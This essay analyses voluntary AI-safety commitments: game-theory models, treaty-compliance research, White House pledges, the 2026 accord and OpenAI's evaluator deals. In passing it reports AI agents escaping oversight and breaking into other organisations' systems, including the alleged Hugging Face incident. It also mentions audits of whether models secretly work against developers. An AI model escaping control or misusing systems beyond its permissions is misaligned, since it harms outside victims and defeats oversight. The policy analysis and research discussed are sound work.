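A strict law could also discourage risks that are worth taking. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) model two developers racing for a prize. A developer that skips safety work moves faster, but it may suffer a disaster and lose everything. If skipping the work makes developers 1.5 times as fast, both do better overall by skipping it when the chance of disaster is below about 33%. Above about 78%, they tend to choose safety without a rule. Between those thresholds, both would do better by being safe, but competition leads them to skip the work.

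A penalty for all unsafe development would help in the middle range but would also slow developers down where the risk is low. A regulator may not know in advance which range applies. Han and colleagues therefore let the developers choose whether to promise to develop safely. The promise takes effect only if both make it, and only a developer that breaks it faces a penalty, either from its rival or from a public body. If one developer refuses to promise, a rival that was willing to commit will skip safety work too. In the researchers' calculations, this arrangement led developers to work safely more often in the middle range than penalties alone did, and left them free to move fast where the risk was low.

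But in this model only developers have payoffs, and a disaster harms only the one that took the risk. If it also did outsiders harm equal to ten times the value of the prize, then by the same arithmetic, speed would be the better choice only when the chance of disaster was below about 4%, instead of 33%. It would then be much harder to justify letting a developer refuse the promise.

New York's RAISE Act resembles this scheme in that it penalises a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. The developer must publish a framework but can promise less in it, whereas developers in the model can only promise to be safe or make no promise. The penalty is also small, with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation, which OpenAI takes in about every ten minutes.

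Arbel would rather reward safety, for example through tax credits for safety research and for customers who buy certified systems. A reward R for the safer course works like an expected fine of the same size, so the developer refrains if pC + R > B. One of Arbel's examples is a 10% tax credit on the use of certified models. If half of OpenAI's annual sales of $50 billion qualified, its customers would save $2.5 billion a year, and OpenAI would have a strong reason to keep its certificate. Somebody would still have to decide which systems to certify, and Arbel concedes that scores on many safety tests mainly reflect a model's capability.

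## Whether developers keep their voluntary promises

A developer that promises to test its next model and then tests it has kept its word, but the promise may not have changed its behavior, since it may already have planned the tests. Political scientists faced the same problem with treaties. By the 1990s, one group of scholars had found that governments mostly comply with their treaties, although hardly anyone punishes violations. They inferred that violations usually come from vague wording, lack of means or changed circumstances, and that governments need help more than threats. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that governments mostly comply but rejected this explanation. They argued that most treaties require governments to do little more than they would have done anyway.

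They illustrate this with a story about a school board member who has cut the music budget. She attends 15 concerts in her district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and 15 in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make few mistakes, so she decides rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces, playing Haydn instead of Mahler. She can't judge the effect of the cuts by counting mistakes unless she also accounts for the difficulty of the music.

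### How deep a promise goes

Downs and his co-authors use "depth" to mean the extent to which a treaty makes governments depart from what they would have done without it. A developer's promise has depth in the same sense. If a company would test a new model for 30 days anyway, a promise to test for 35 days has a depth of five days, and a promise to test for 120 days has a depth of 90. A company that promises 120 days and tests for only 75 has broken its promise, but it has added 45 days of testing, whereas keeping a 35-day promise would have added only five.

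Deep promises are also harder to enforce. If each extra day of testing costs a company $10 million and breaking a promise costs it $200 million in lost trust, it will keep a promise of five extra days, which costs $50 million, but break a promise of 90, which would cost $900 million. Downs and colleagues give the example of two countries that agree to lower their tariffs from 100%. If one cheats, the other abandons the agreement for a time. Threatening to abandon it for two periods is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even threatening to abandon it forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because larger cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the benefits of the treaty.

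Downs and his co-authors object to using governments' good record of complying with shallow agreements to predict whether they would comply with deep ones. They see nothing wrong with shallow treaties themselves, and a shallow promise still has some value.

In July 2023, developers made several promises to the White House, including to have outsiders test their models. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations before release since GPT-4, which came out that March, so this promise required little change from OpenAI, at least. Anthropic's former promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models would have required a far bigger departure from its normal work.

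How much a promise demands of a company can change after the company makes it. When Anthropic first published its policy in 2023, none of its models was close to the more dangerous levels of capability, so the promise did not restrict it that year. By 2026 its models were far more capable and it had much more revenue to lose. A company may therefore have kept a promise for three years without the promise ever being hard to keep.

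### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made the first White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined a year later. The eight commitments included testing models, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, labelling AI-generated pictures and sound, and reporting publicly on what models can do. The July version covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company that always stayed a little behind the best models could have signed it without taking on any duties. The September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best.

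Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments down into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on about three-quarters of them. The whole team settled the rest. The two researchers disagreed partly because the commitments were vague. For example, companies promised to protect children without saying how.

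The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the companies that found the promises easiest to keep signed first and scored best, which is the selection problem that Downs and his co-authors describe.

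The score doesn't measure how much the commitments changed companies' behavior, because nobody knows what each company would have done without them. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, a practice that Wang and her co-authors call "clearly incentivized by market forces". To sell a model, a developer has to tell people what it can do. OpenAI had promised to report both capabilities and limitations, but it got the point only for capabilities.

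### Why weight security scored 17%

The lowest average, 17%, was for the security of model weights. This is surprising because protecting the weights is clearly in a developer's own interest, so one would expect developers to keep this promise even if they broke others.

But the study scored companies only on published evidence of what they did. A company could have protected its model weights perfectly and still scored zero if it published nothing about how. It may also have had good reason not to publish, because details of security measures can help attackers. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything about how they met it.

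Eleven companies scored zero, and some of them had little to protect. Wang and her co-authors note that several signatories largely don't develop models. Meta did develop them, but it released the weights of its main models at the time. The other five companies averaged a little over half. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and only Anthropic mentioned a programme to detect threats from its own staff. At least one company met each indicator, so evidently some companies don't consider it too dangerous to publish something about their security. The 17% average is good evidence that most of these companies told the public very little, but it hardly shows that they left their weights exposed.

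The next-lowest score, 34%, was for rewarding outsiders who find and report flaws in a company's systems. Undisclosed programmes are a less likely explanation for this low score, because a reward works only if people know about it. Eight companies scored zero, and most of them probably had no suitable programme.

### What has changed since 2024

The study ends just before several developers' public promises about their safety frameworks fell due. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

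Publishing a framework is fairly cheap, and by Zhu's count twelve companies did so. Keeping the second promise could be very expensive, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. A company can therefore weaken the promise later by rewriting its framework, and outsiders may struggle to tell whether it has.

Cooperation with the government has grown. In 2024 only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with it, because they had signed testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes as the first of their kind. By May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined them, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The agreements let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate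 models before and after their release. By the same test, four of the 16 signatories would now get the point instead of two. (xAI never signed the 2023 commitments.)

This looks like progress on a promise that Google and Microsoft made in 2023, but it came almost three years later, after the White House had begun to pay more attention to safety. The government also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit its new priorities. If a company keeps a promise only once officials press for it, the company is at least partly being coerced.

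### Cheap promises and expensive ones

The record looks different when the promises are arranged by what they cost.

| Promise | Cost to the developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Describe what a model can do (2023) | Almost none, since it helps sales | All 16 signatories did so |
| Test for all the listed risks (2023) | Low to moderate | OpenAI and Anthropic published proof |
| Share safety information with the government (2023) | Low to moderate | Two signatories by 2024, at least four by May 2026 |
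| Publish a safety framework (Seoul, 2024) | Low at first | Twelve companies did so, and several have rewritten theirs |
| Give outside evaluators an employee's access (2026) | Moderate | OpenAI has granted part of it |
| Pause if safeguards fall behind (Anthropic) | High | Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026 |
| Limit the pace of development alone | Very high | No leading developer seems to have promised it |

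Developers have mostly kept the least burdensome promises, delayed or weakened some of those in the middle, and rewritten or avoided the most burdensome. Downs and his co-authors would expect this pattern where nobody punishes a broken promise. However, the burdens are rough judgements, and six or seven promises are too few to prove a rule. The assessment of the two 2023 promises in the middle of the table also depends on what companies chose to publish.

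OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 may be an exception. OpenAI took one of its stated reasons from its own safety framework, so it may have been keeping an expensive promise. But the break-in at Hugging Face also gave it other reasons to stop.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its main terms. Each company promised to:

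- run "robust internal controls" that monitor its models during training and deployment for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, and that keep them from getting into computer systems in unintended ways;
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing all this.

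Parts of the accord required little change from some signatories. OpenAI, for example, had worked with outside evaluators for years, and its board had had a safety committee since 2024. Taken literally, the first commitment would require much more change. Models from four of the six signatories had broken into other organisations' computers that year, and those companies would have to stop such break-ins.

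How much a company has to change depends on what counts as "robust", which nobody has settled. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the government has not appointed a common auditor and that there is no single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards themselves. A company could therefore adopt weak controls and choose an auditor who finds that they work as intended.

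None of the four commitments limits how fast a company may develop its models, although in Gan's model extra safety work achieves much less if labs keep racing. The commitments also don't require a company to withhold a model that fails an audit, or require anyone to publish the auditors' findings. The board committee receives the reports, but customers may never see them and so can't respond by switching to another company.

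*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* borrows a definition of accountability under which somebody must be able to see what a company does, require it to justify itself, and impose consequences if the answer isn't good enough. Under the accord, auditors can see at least some of what a company does and the board committee can demand explanations, but nobody outside the company gains the power to impose consequences. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but they create no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

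The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank that generally favours light regulation, welcomes the accord as a flexible form of self-regulation but finds several gaps. A new frontier developer that never signed would not be bound by it, unless courts came to treat the accord as the industry's normal standard of care. Small companies had no say in rules that may eventually govern them. The accord also does not limit what the government may do to a signatory that fails to meet its commitments. Cato worries that officials could punish companies they dislike, and cites the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic as a warning.

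### When a broken promise is deception

The accord may have some legal force, because consumer law forbids companies to deceive people, and a company that ignores its public commitment may have misled its customers. Cato notes that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a signatory that breaks its public promises.

A deception case would be easier to prove for some promises than for others. If a company says it monitors every training run and its records show that it doesn't, it has made a false statement of fact. A claim that its controls are robust is harder to disprove, because the company can find an expert who agrees. A promise about the future is harder still to prove deceptive, since a company may sincerely intend to keep its word and later change its mind. Anthropic announced that it was dropping its promise to pause, so customers who signed up afterwards could hardly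 claim that the old promise had misled them.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's systems. Because the assurances were about how OpenAI was already working, a court can check them against the company's records.

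Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. The court has not ruled.

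The suit doesn't depend on the accord, which came two months after the break-in. Bonta alleges deception, but he also claims that OpenAI's conduct was a public nuisance because it endangered the public. A company can create a nuisance without having promised anything. If California wins on that ground only, the case will do little to settle whether a broken promise is enough for liability.

Legal penalties would make deep promises easier to enforce, but they would also discourage companies from making them. In the testing example, the company broke its 120-day promise because keeping it cost $900 million and breaking it cost only $200 million. If it also expected to lose $800 million in court, it would keep the promise. But it could avoid that risk by promising only 35 days. Unless a law requires companies to publish detailed assurances, those that do so give prosecutors more statements to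 use against them than those that publish none.

### What the signatories have done since

The White House set up an AI task force, which adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The accord had no deadlines until the task force met the signatories on 3 December. CNA reports that each company agreed that by 31 December it would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. The companies have until 31 January 2027, a month after the auditors are due, to adopt minimum standards for those controls, and will "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date.

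OpenAI had acted earlier, signing agreements with four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) on 16 November, the day California sued. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying this work supports its commitments under the accord. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests of whether its models behave as intended.

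Altman had promised more than this in September, when he matched Anthropic's pledge to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four agreements and thinks they plausibly meet the accord, but concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives the evaluators access to some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs, whereas an employee can usually follow up a suspicion unrelated to the task she was hired for.

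The terms for Apollo show how much of the pledge OpenAI has kept. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months, examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this, and it will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but it may not request cuts just because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how any cuts affect its conclusions.

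These terms protect OpenAI's secrets but make it harder for the company to hide bad news. They seem to go further than the accord, which doesn't require auditors to publish. Mowshowitz sees Goodfire's agreement as closer to ordinary contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI has described the four agreements as a first phase, and it could still give later evaluators the access Altman promised.
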